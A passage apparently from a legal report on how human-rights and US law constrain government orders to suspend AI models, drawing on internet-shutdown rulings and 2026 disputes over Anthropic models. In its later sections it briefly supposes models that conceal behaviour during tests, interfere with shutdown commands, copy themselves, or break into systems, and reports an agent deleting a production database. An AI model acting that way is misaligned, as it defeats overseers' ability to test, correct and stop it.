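Limits on property are easier for the government to justify, since the first Protocol lets states control its use in the general interest. The right to a fair hearing has no similar list of exceptions, but a court can hear a company soon after an urgent order without breaching that right. A derogation would not allow the government to shut the courts out altogether. The Human Rights Committee requires an effective remedy even in an emergency, although a state may adjust its procedures. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a derogation did not excuse Turkish courts for failing to properly examine a dismissed worker's arguments.

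A derogation temporarily lifts a treaty obligation, but a minister would still need a legal basis in national law to issue an emergency order.

A state would almost never need to derogate from its treaty obligations to suspend one AI model, because a lawful and proportionate order would be allowed as an ordinary limitation on rights. If closing one user's account would have worked as well, the order would fail the tests for both limitation and derogation, since a measure that goes further than necessary is neither proportionate nor strictly required.

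The difficult case is an order to switch off most of a country's AI services for weeks, perhaps because officials cannot tell which copies of a dangerous model are still running. In normal times, a court might find the order disproportionate because it would cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A derogation would help the government mainly because European judges give states wide latitude to decide what an emergency requires.

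The best argument for derogating in such a case is that it keeps exceptional measures separate from ordinary law. If judges stretched the usual limits on free expression to uphold a nationwide shutdown, later ministers could cite the ruling when there was no emergency. With a derogation, the government has to announce what it is doing, explain it to other states and end it when the danger passes. The notice would especially matter to other governments, whose own citizens might have lost the same service. Alan Greene made a related case about Covid-19 on the blog Strasbourg Observers in April 2020, urging states to use Article 15 and arguing that critics had played down the "protective potential" of emergency powers.

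The best argument against derogating comes from the Human Rights Committee, which considers that states can generally manage a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident with the ordinary restrictions on rights such as freedom of movement and assembly. Damage by an AI system to part of the electricity supply resembles an industrial accident more than a war. Under the Siracusa Principles, too, a derogating measure is not strictly required if ordinary limitations would be adequate. A government that derogates anyway may also come to use its emergency powers for other purposes, as France did with the climate summit.

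The Committee's argument is convincing for nearly every incident governments have faced so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Greene's argument becomes stronger as a shutdown grows wider and longer. If a shutdown were nationwide, openly derogating would be better than relying on a limitation that a court had to stretch to cover it.

### A ban that depends on nationality

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain faced an emergency but ruled against it over a measure aimed only at foreigners. Parliament had allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain could not deport, usually because they risked torture at home. To do this, the government derogated from the right to liberty. It detained most of the eleven men in the case without charge for between one and a half and three and a quarter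 years, and left British suspects free.

The dispute first went to a specialist British tribunal, which found in *A, X and Y, and others v Secretary of State* (2002) that the threat was not confined to foreigners and that many British nationals also met the definition of a suspected international terrorist. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the measures were disproportionate and discriminatory.

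The government tried to reopen the question before the European judges, arguing that only foreigners could be deported, that they posed the greater risk, and that a state could deal with the worst danger first. The judges found no evidence that foreigners were more dangerous. Britain had used an immigration measure against a security problem, which left British suspects untouched and placed the whole burden on foreigners. Nine of the men won, and the other two lost because they had left Britain within three months, while officials were still arranging their removal.

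If a European government copied the June 2026 letter, which required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, it might say that it feared hackers. Some hackers are its own citizens, so the ban would miss part of the danger while cutting off every foreign student and engineer in the country. A rule for everyone, such as blocking dangerous requests or checking the identity of users who make them, would fit the aim better. Calling the ban an export control might not make it lawful, since the judges in 2009 looked past the immigration label to the measure's purpose.

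The comparison has limits. Losing access to a chatbot is far less serious than spending three years in a high-security prison, and the judges put particular weight on the loss of liberty. Export law, like immigration law, has also long distinguished between citizens and foreigners. If the danger came from foreign intelligence services, a ban on people acting for them would be easier to defend than the British detentions were. A ban on every foreigner would still need evidence that nationality was a reasonable guide to the risk.

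The Covenant's ban on discriminatory derogations does not mention nationality. A government could cite that omission, but the Human Rights Committee maintains that states can never suspend some elements of the right to equal treatment. Britain lost its case under Article 15 of the European Convention even though that article does not mention discrimination.

Foreigners inside the country would have the strongest claim, because they are clearly within its jurisdiction. In June, the Anthropic employees on temporary visas would have had a stronger claim than the customers in Toronto.

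### Court review during a derogation

Turkey derogated from the European Convention on 21 July 2016, six days after an attempted military coup. Its notice did not name the rights it was suspending. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the notice because neither side had challenged it on that point.

Mehmet Hasan Altan, a journalist, went into pre-trial detention in September 2016. The evidence was mainly two articles, remarks on television the day before Turkey's coup attempt, an account at a particular bank and a one-dollar note with an F in its serial number. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that this did not justify detaining him, but two lower courts refused to release him.

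The European judges agreed that the coup attempt had created an emergency but found, by six votes to one, that Turkey had violated Altan's rights to liberty and free expression. They reasoned that detention without reasonable suspicion was unlawful and so could not be strictly required by the emergency. They added that a government must not use an emergency as a pretext for limiting political debate. A state that suspended a chatbot because of its political answers would face the same objection, whatever emergency it had declared.

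Altan lost his complaint that the Constitutional Court took too long to decide his case, which matters for AI companies. The ruling took fourteen months and three days. The European judges would not normally have called that speedy, but they accepted it because the case raised new questions, the Constitutional Court had received more than 100,000 applications since the coup attempt, and other courts had reviewed the detention at least every thirty days. A developer that waited fourteen months for a ruling could win its case but lose its customers in the meantime. The decision gives the developer some support if nobody else reviewed the order during the wait, because the judges relied partly on the regular reviews of Altan's detention.

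### The United States

These treaties have very little force in American courts. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles were not self-executing, so people cannot enforce them in court unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the Covenant binds the country internationally but does not create obligations that federal courts can enforce. The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it, and it cannot join the European Convention, which is open only to European states and the European Union. It also has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee.

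An American judge might still use the Covenant to interpret an unclear statute, under an old rule that courts should avoid reading an act of Congress as conflicting with international law if another reading is possible. The rule would not help against a statute that clearly authorised the order. A company or customer challenging an order like Lutnick's would have to rely on the US Constitution and American statutes. A user in Oslo who lost access to Fable 5 in June had no claim under these treaties that an American court would enforce.

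## Proportionality, and how courts have applied it to network cuts

With or without a derogation, a government that cuts off a service usually has to show that the cut was proportionate. Courts in Europe, India, Canada and many other places apply much the same test. The Supreme Court of India (2020) explained it in unusual detail in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about an internet shutdown in Kashmir. It adopted a version that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had developed.

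### The four steps

1. Legitimate aim. The government must pursue a purpose the law accepts. Protecting an electricity company from hackers qualifies, and punishing a critic does not.
2. Suitability. The measure must help to achieve the aim, though it need not achieve it fully. Cutting the grid supply to a data centre whose generators start at once would not help at all.
3. Least restrictive means. No milder measure would do the job.
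4. Overall balance. The good that the measure does must outweigh the harm to the people whose rights it restricts. Even if withdrawing a model that hospitals use were the only way to stop a trickle of spam, the government would have to put up with the spam.

Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the requirement of least restrictive means. Under the German approach, as the Indian judges describe it, a milder alternative counts only if it is equally effective. Milder measures are usually at least slightly less effective, so the government tends to pass this test and the case depends on the overall balance. Canadian judges require the government to impair the right as little as possible, even if that makes the measure somewhat less effective. Taken literally, this requirement would defeat almost any measure, because a slightly milder one nearly always exists.

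The Indian judges adopted a middle approach from the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Under it, a court lists the feasible alternatives, keeps those that would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", and then compares how much each would achieve and how much it would harm people's rights. The choice of approach matters a great deal for AI, because closing some accounts is never as certain to work as switching off the model.

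Indian courts have since added a requirement of safeguards against abuse, according to Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Proportionality in theory, not practice*.

### The nearest American rules

US courts have no general proportionality test. The closest equivalent is narrow tailoring, which applies when the government restricts speech. If the government restricts speech because of its content, it must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice confined sexual cable channels to late-night hours on many systems, because cable companies could instead block the channels for any household that asked. By the same reasoning, a court would prefer closing particular accounts to withdrawing a model.

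The government has more freedom to restrict speech when its reason is unrelated to content. It must avoid restricting substantially more speech than necessary and take milder options seriously, but it need not choose the mildest one. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot exclusion zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts because the state had not shown that it seriously tried less intrusive tools.

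The Supreme Court applied the looser standard to a whole platform in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The justices upheld the law because it aimed to keep the personal data of some 170 million American users from the Chinese government. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as limits on data sharing, but the justices said the government did not have to choose the least restrictive option.

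Outside free speech, American officials generally have to consider milder measures only where Congress requires it by statute. For example, before the Pentagon can exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", a senior official must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon applied that label to Anthropic in early 2026, its first use against a US company, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A court then blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction, according to the digital rights group EFF.

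A strict duty of this kind can keep a regulator from using its powers. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to choose the "least burdensome" way to control a dangerous chemical. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not properly weighed the alternatives. The agency hardly used the power again, and Congress removed the phrase in 2016.

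The export control statute behind the June 2026 order has only a weak version of the duty. Its opening statement of policy commits the United States to using export controls "only to the extent necessary", but it does not require the Commerce Secretary to record which alternatives officials considered.

### Blocks that caught unrelated websites

The leading European ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli, Turkey, ordered a block on one website, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The site used Google Sites, a free service on which many people publish pages. The telecoms directorate told the court that it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, because the owner lived abroad and had no server certificate. The court agreed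 the next day.

Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on Google Sites and lost access to his pages. He asked the Denizli court to block only the address of the offending site, but the court refused, citing the directorate's advice. Nearly three years later he still could not reach his pages, even though the prosecution had ended because nobody could identify the accused.

The European judges ruled unanimously that Turkey had violated Yıldırım's freedom of expression and awarded him €7,500. The Denizli court had relied on the directorate's claim without checking whether a narrower block was possible. It had also given no weight to how much lawful material would be blocked.

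The judges found the Turkish statute itself inadequate because it did not require courts to examine whether blocking the whole service was necessary. They did not decide whether the block was proportionate. A European law on AI shutdowns could fail in the same way if it lacked such a requirement, before a court examined any particular order.

Turkey's courts had also blocked YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010 over ten videos that they considered insulting to Atatürk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey YouTube ban violated freedom of expression*. Three law professors won their case in Strasbourg in 2015. The case matters for AI customers because the professors were users of the blocked service, not its owners.

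The European Court of Human Rights' *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) concerned a cheaper and cruder method, blocking by IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. In December 2012 Russia's drug control agency wanted to block a collection of folk tales about cannabis, so the telecoms regulator, Roskomnadzor, put the site's IP address on a national blocklist. Vladimir Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing had the same address because both sites rented space from the American company DreamHost. Russian internet providers blocked both until March 2013.

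Russian judges ruled that the regulator had followed the law, and did not consider the effect on Kharitonov. The Constitutional Court blamed the hosting company for failing to act on the illegal content. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of freedom of expression and of the right to an effective remedy, and awarded Kharitonov €10,000. It held that an agency must aim a block strictly at the illegal material and prevent arbitrary side effects, regardless of how others carry out the block. The regulator could have used a common internet tool to list every site at the address, but the law did not require it to check. A Slovak research group told the court that 97% of the 6.5 million online resources blocked in Russia in June 2017 had only shared infrastructure with a target.

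The judges decided three other Russian cases the same day. Inforrm (2020), a blog on media law, classifies Kharitonov's case as collateral blocking. In the others, officials had blocked an entire website because of a single page or file, or whole news outlets because of their coverage.

In the hypothetical Tern case, the minister who cut the power to a data centre hall made the same mistake as Roskomnadzor by not checking who else would be affected. The owner could have supplied a list of tenants in minutes, and it would have included the hospital and the newspaper. If there is no time even to get the list, the minister's position is somewhat better, but only until the list arrives.

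### Shutdowns without a law

African courts have mostly struck down internet shutdowns because the governments could not name a law that allowed them. During protests over presidential term limits in 2017, Togo cut internet access on 5–10 September and again on 19–21 September, according to Digital Watch's *ECOWAS*. Seven organisations and a journalist challenged the shutdowns at the ECOWAS Court, the regional court for West African states, in *Amnesty International Togo v. Togo* (2020). The government argued that hate speech and incitement were spreading and that it feared a civil war.

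The judges accepted that the argument "has merit" but ruled against Togo because it had not shown them any law under which it could restrict access. They described internet access as a derivative right, one that people need in order to exercise another right, here freedom of expression. They ordered Togo to pay each applicant two million CFA francs, prevent another shutdown, and pass laws that protect free expression.

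The judges never considered whether Togo could have taken a milder measure. The applicants alleged that the government had told the network operators to keep diplomatic and government services online. If so, the operators could evidently separate some users from others, and a hospital would have had a strong claim to the same exemption.

The ECOWAS Court has since also ruled against Guinea over restrictions around its 2020 referendum and presidential election, according to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*. In May 2025 it ruled against Senegal, which had cut internet services and social media in June and July 2023 after the conviction of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko (ECOWAS Court, 2025). Senegal had defended the cuts on grounds of public order and national security. One applicant, the IT consultant Ndiaga Gueye, also proved a violation of his right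 to work, which could interest a developer whose business depends on a model. The award was small, at 250,000 CFA francs for each applicant, according to The Gambia Journal.

In July 2026, Mozambique's Constitutional Council held that a government must have lawful authority to order a shutdown before it can try to justify one, according to CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026).

These rulings would be little help against a government that had passed a clear law on AI shutdowns, because the argument would then be about proportionality. They also have not ended network shutdowns. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, October 2026) reported that shutdowns with no end date were increasing every year.

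### Kashmir and New Caledonia

On 4 August 2019 the Indian authorities cut mobile phones, landlines and internet access in the Kashmir valley, just before the government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition for about two months. The government told the Supreme Court that it lacked the technology to allow some internet services and block others. The judges replied that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time.

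India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that any suspension must be proportionate, and that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely. It told the authorities to immediately consider restoring hospital services, government websites and limited online banking wherever the wider internet was likely to stay off. Those services are a useful starting point for exemptions from an AI order.

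But the judges did not restore the connection and left the government to review its own orders. The Wire, an Indian news site, objected that the court never explained why it could not strike down restrictions it considered unreasonable. Maheshwari and Daka argue that Indian courts have since recited the test without applying it. The state of Manipur kept a shutdown in place for more than 200 days in 2023, even after the violence had eased, and other states have cut access to stop students cheating in exams. The newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that in October 2026 India's Supreme Court declared internet access itself a fundamental right, in a case about online safety.

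France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2025), came closer to describing a lawful suspension. Riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, on 13 May 2024 over plans to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died. On 14 May the Prime Minister decided to block TikTok there because users were posting calls to violence, which the app's algorithms spread quickly. The block lasted until 29 May.

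The statute on states of emergency lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but that was not the reason here. The Conseil d'État nevertheless found a legal basis in its own case law. Since the First World War it has allowed officials to go beyond their normal powers in "exceptional circumstances" if the measure is indispensable. The government may therefore suspend a whole online service without a specific statute, provided also that no milder technical option is immediately available and that the suspension lasts no longer than officials need to find one and put it in place.

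The judges found that the Prime Minister had been entitled to block TikTok at the start. They annulled the block as unlawful because it was to last as long as the disorder did, even if a milder measure, such as disabling some of the app's features, became possible in the meantime.

The reasoning in the French TikTok ruling suits AI incidents well because it lets officials stop a model before they understand what it is doing, provided they use the time to find out how much of the service they can safely restore. But *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, warns that the ruling could vastly expand the executive's emergency powers, because judges supplied a power that parliament had not. France might have lost at the outset under the reasoning of the ECOWAS judges, who expected national legislation.

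The ruling also came more than ten months after TikTok returned. In May 2024 an urgent-applications judge had refused to lift the block because the applicants had not shown an immediate effect on their own situation, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. An AI company could probably show such an effect more easily, since it can count the customers it is losing.

### Free speech and access to AI models

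Users can rely on the network rulings only if access to an AI model is also part of a protected right. This should not be difficult to establish in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Yıldırım v. Turkey* that freedom of expression covers the means of spreading information as well as its content, and French courts treat access to online services as part of that freedom. A person who asks a model about a medical condition or a new law is seeking information.

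The UN Human Rights Committee is even stricter about websites and similar systems. In its 2011 general comment on free expression, which the Strasbourg judges quoted, it wrote that restrictions should generally be "content-specific" and that generic bans on particular sites and systems breach the Covenant. The Committee had censorship in mind, and it would be a stretch to read the comment as a ban on withdrawing a faulty product.

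The American argument goes back to the 1990s, when EFF challenged export controls on encryption software on behalf of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal court held that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide again. EFF argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns, and that freedom of expression requires access to such models.

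Courts have also recognised that code both expresses ideas and performs functions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code but the government may regulate its functional side under the looser standard. Model weights are further from speech than a program someone wrote, because no person chose the numbers to convey anything.

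A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a Florida judge was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which is probably the strongest ground for an AI company.

Whether users have that right depends on where they are. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A Canadian living in New York has a much better chance of claiming the right than one in Toronto.

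The free-expression argument against these orders is weakest for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. When an agent logs into a server and changes a database, the government can regulate that act as it would if a person had done it. An order that disabled such actions but let the chatbot keep answering questions would be fairly easy to defend.

### The June 2026 order

Lutnick's letter of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. No court has applied a proportionality test to the order. A European or Indian court would probably have ruled against it, mainly because milder measures were available.

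Keeping hacking tools from hostile intelligence services is a legitimate aim. EFF suspects the order may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic spying. If a court found that to be the real purpose, the order would fail on that ground alone. But the department lifted the restrictions within three weeks in return for security commitments, which fits a security motive at least as well as a punitive one.

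The R Street Institute points out that an American could put a question to the model and forward the answer abroad, and that the same jailbreak worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict. These points weaken the case that the order was suitable but don't defeat it, because a suitable measure only has to contribute something to its aim. The order probably did more for security than its wording required, since Anthropic cut off everyone, which also stopped foreigners posing as Americans.

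The government could argue that Anthropic, not Commerce, chose to cut off Americans. Russia's Constitutional Court made a similar argument in Kharitonov's case when it blamed the hosting company, and the European Court of Human Rights did not accept it. Officials should have foreseen the result here too, because Anthropic does not ask for a user's nationality at registration, the R Street Institute notes, and users can easily disguise their location.

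The order is weakest on the least restrictive means test. Commerce could have given Anthropic a short deadline to block the reported technique, and Anthropic had a new filter by the end of the month. Commerce could also have limited Mythos 5 to named organisations from the beginning, as it did two weeks later. That would have been easy because only a small group of trusted partners had the model. If David Sacks is right that officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and it refused, they had tried a milder measure, and a brief suspension of Fable 5 becomes much easier to justify. That would still not explain why the order was to last "until further notice", which is the fault the French judges found in the TikTok block.

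The order's harms and benefits are more closely balanced than its critics suggest. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. EFF cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts argued that this would leave defenders worse off as attackers acquired similar models. If weaker models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic reported, the order's benefit was also small.

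An American court would apply different tests. Commerce would argue for the looser standard the Supreme Court applied in the TikTok case, but there the justices could rely on years of congressional work, while Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. The government's best argument for its authority is that Commerce may license a model's answers because of the technical information in them. But that would be regulating speech for its content, so the stricter standard should apply. The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups after deferring heavily to officials on national security.

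### When the system itself is the danger

In all the network cases, the danger came from people, and the network only carried what they wrote. The feared misuse of Fable 5 would also have come from people. An AI agent that breaks into computers on its own initiative is different, because every customer is running the same faulty product. Its lawful customers are more like passengers booked on an aircraft with a design fault than like Yıldırım, whose pages had nothing to do with the offending site. Withdrawing the model may therefore be the targeted measure, even though it affects every user.

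The government would need evidence that the fault lies in the model the public uses. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not have been enough to justify withdrawing the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it occurred during a test for which OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards.

*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. A human or a simple permission check could have stopped it. In such a case, the developer can remove the agent's ability to delete things while customers keep using its other functions.

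The AI Kill Switch Act would not require officials to find that milder measures would fail before ordering a shutdown. Lieu nevertheless describes the bill as graduated, with a shutdown only as a last resort, and complains that in June the government had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

Officials should not have to try each milder measure first, though. If an agent is shutting down hospital equipment, every failed attempt may lead to deaths. The least restrictive measure is the mildest one that officials reasonably expect to work in the time they have, and a court can hold them to that standard.

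Proportionality is harder to judge when a model conceals what it does, because officials cannot confirm that a filter works if the model behaves well only during tests. They may reasonably refuse to rely on a safeguard that nobody can check. But a government could claim that any advanced model conceals its behavior, much as India claimed that it lacked the technology for anything but a blackout. Judges should therefore ask for specific evidence that the model in question has concealed something, and expect the developer to get a chance during the suspension to prove that a narrower measure would work.

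### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer sells an AI model to 40,000 business customers with one account each. Criminals control 200 of the accounts (0.5%) and use each one for 50 attempted break-ins a day, or 10,000 in total. Another 200 customers are hospitals with no involvement in the break-ins. The developer runs the model in two data centres, either of which can carry the full load. The first also houses 300 unrelated companies. The government is considering four orders.

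| Order | Effect on the 39,800 lawful customers | Break-in attempts left each day |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the 200 accounts | None | 0 |
| Throttle the model by 80% | All keep a fifth of their normal use | About 2,000 |
| Withdraw the model | All lose it, including the hospitals | 0 |
| Disconnect the first data centre | Brief interruption; 300 other companies go offline | 10,000 once traffic moves |

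Suspending the accounts is clearly the right order. Throttling harms every customer and still allows a fifth of the attacks, or more if the criminals save their remaining requests for the best targets. Withdrawal stops the attacks but cuts off 199 lawful customers for every criminal account. Disconnecting the data centre fails the suitability test because the second site takes over and the attacks resume.

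In practice the developer would make mistakes. Suppose its detection system finds 90% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. The developer then suspends 180 criminals and 398 lawful customers, so more than two thirds of the suspended accounts are lawful. About two of those lawful accounts belong to hospitals, and 1,000 attempts a day continue.

The two approaches to least restrictive means give different answers here. Under the German approach, suspension is not equally effective, so withdrawal passes this test and the judges must decide whether stopping the last 1,000 attempts justifies cutting off another 39,402 lawful customers. Under the approach the Indian judges took from Bilchitz, stopping 90% of the attacks achieves the aim in a real and substantial way, so suspension is clearly preferable unless the remaining attacks are catastrophic. Under either approach,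 someone should check each hospital by hand before closing its account.

Suppose instead that suspension fails because the criminals open new accounts with stolen identities, and by the next morning there are 9,000 attempts a day. The developer still has narrower measures to try before withdrawing the model. It could pause new registrations, which would not affect existing customers. If the criminals have already registered spare accounts, it could limit the model to customers whose identity it can confirm. If it can confirm 30,000 on the first day, including every hospital, the other 10,000 lose access until it has checked them.

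Withdrawal becomes necessary only if criminals are also working through confirmed accounts, perhaps with stolen passwords, and the government should then try to exempt the hospitals. It would also have to show that the criminals could not quickly switch to a rival model. If they could, withdrawal would cause harm with little benefit.

The answer changes more sharply if nobody is misusing the model. Suppose that in one week, on 200 accounts, the model broke into other companies' systems without anyone asking it to. The 0.5% is then the model's weekly failure rate, and any customer could be affected. If the government suspends those 200 accounts, it should expect another 199 incidents the following week, because the remaining 39,800 customers run the same model. Throttling by 80% might reduce the number to about 40, if incidents fall in line with use. That could allow time to find a solution,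 but the fault would remain.

The mildest order likely to work would stop the model from acting on other systems but let it keep answering questions. If the developer cannot do that reliably, the government can justify withdrawing the model from everyone. Exempting the 200 hospitals would now lead to about one incident a week, starting inside a hospital's network, so giving them a few hours to move to an earlier version would be safer.

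The overall balance still matters. If they did no damage and exposed nothing sensitive, 200 intrusions a week by the model might not justify taking a tool away from 40,000 businesses, and a deadline for repairs would be enough. If some had disabled ambulance dispatch systems, the government could withdraw the model the same day.

Disconnecting a data centre would be proportionate only if the developer could no longer shut down the model, for example because the model was interfering with the shutdown command. The government would then need to disconnect both sites at once. At the first site, it should ask the operator to isolate the developer's servers before cutting off the other 300 companies, unless the delay would let the model copy itself elsewhere.

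## Hearings, secrecy and court review

Someone has to check whether officials had their facts right and whether a milder order would have worked. A company can normally argue its case before an order takes effect, but in an emergency it may have to obey first. A later hearing then helps only if the company knows the government's reasons and reaches a judge while the order still matters.

### When a hearing can wait

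The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to object beforehand. The classic exception is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a city may destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing. Chicago's inspectors had decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold storage warehouse had gone bad, and the warehouse refused to hand them over for destruction. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, who would lose unless a jury agreed that the food was bad.

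The inspectors had also blocked the warehouse's other business until they got the barrels. The Court said this seemed indefensible, although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. An official who cuts power to a whole data centre to stop one tenant's model is in much the same position.

Courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed, and when, by the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose against the government's interest, including the harm delay could cause. They also ask how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much additional procedure would lower that risk. George Eldridge lost because the Court held that the government could stop his disability benefits on written evidence and give him a full hearing later. With an AI order, the risk of a mistake will often matter most. Officials should call the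 developer, even in the middle of the night, if the call would show that they had misread a test result.

When a hearing comes after the emergency action, it has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had given a racehorse trainer a fifteen-day suspension after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension to start immediately but rejected a procedure under which the trainer could serve all of it before anyone ruled on his challenge. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed a regulator up to ninety days to rule on a bank president's suspension, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him.

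To challenge an order, a company also needs to know the evidence behind it. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment (CFIUS) ordered it to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls had no right to see classified material, and the court did not question the President's view that the projects were a threat.

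Judge Garcia (2026) applied the same rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese technology company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and let it respond before finalising the listing. But the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back without cancelling the listing, so a developer could win on the same ground and its model could still stay offline.

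Publishing evidence of a jailbreak could teach others the technique, but the developer is usually the only organisation that can repair the flaw. Officials therefore have little reason to withhold the evidence from the developer unless they distrust the company or need to protect a source. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but a technical mistake may go unnoticed without the developer's engineers there.

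### The Pentagon's ban on buying from Anthropic

In 2026 two courts applied these rules to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The government was restricting its own purchases and its contractors' dealings with the company. Neither case was about a shutdown, and the public could still use Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court under each.

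| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Company's right to respond under the statute | None | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Milder measures | Officials must find in writing that none is reasonably available | Same |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

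### The California ruling

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, through Judge Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

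Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the designation. The company knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version. Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding at a hearing.

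The government argued that a chance to seek reconsideration afterwards was enough. Lin accepted that it can be enough in a genuine emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials freeze it. But the Pentagon had shown no urgency. Its remaining worry was about future versions of Claude, and it controlled when to install those. Secrecy didn't explain the lack of notice either, since the government later filed its entire record publicly.

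The statute's other safeguards had also failed. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. The majority considered the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as the Pentagon needed.

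Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same events and treated them as much less significant. In one, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of the model, but the chief executive then confirmed that the company had no objection.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Lin applied a definition that requires an adversary. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority read that word as requiring no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority also called for more deference to the government's judgement on national security. Lin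 acknowledged the duty to defer but concluded that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to expect sabotage.

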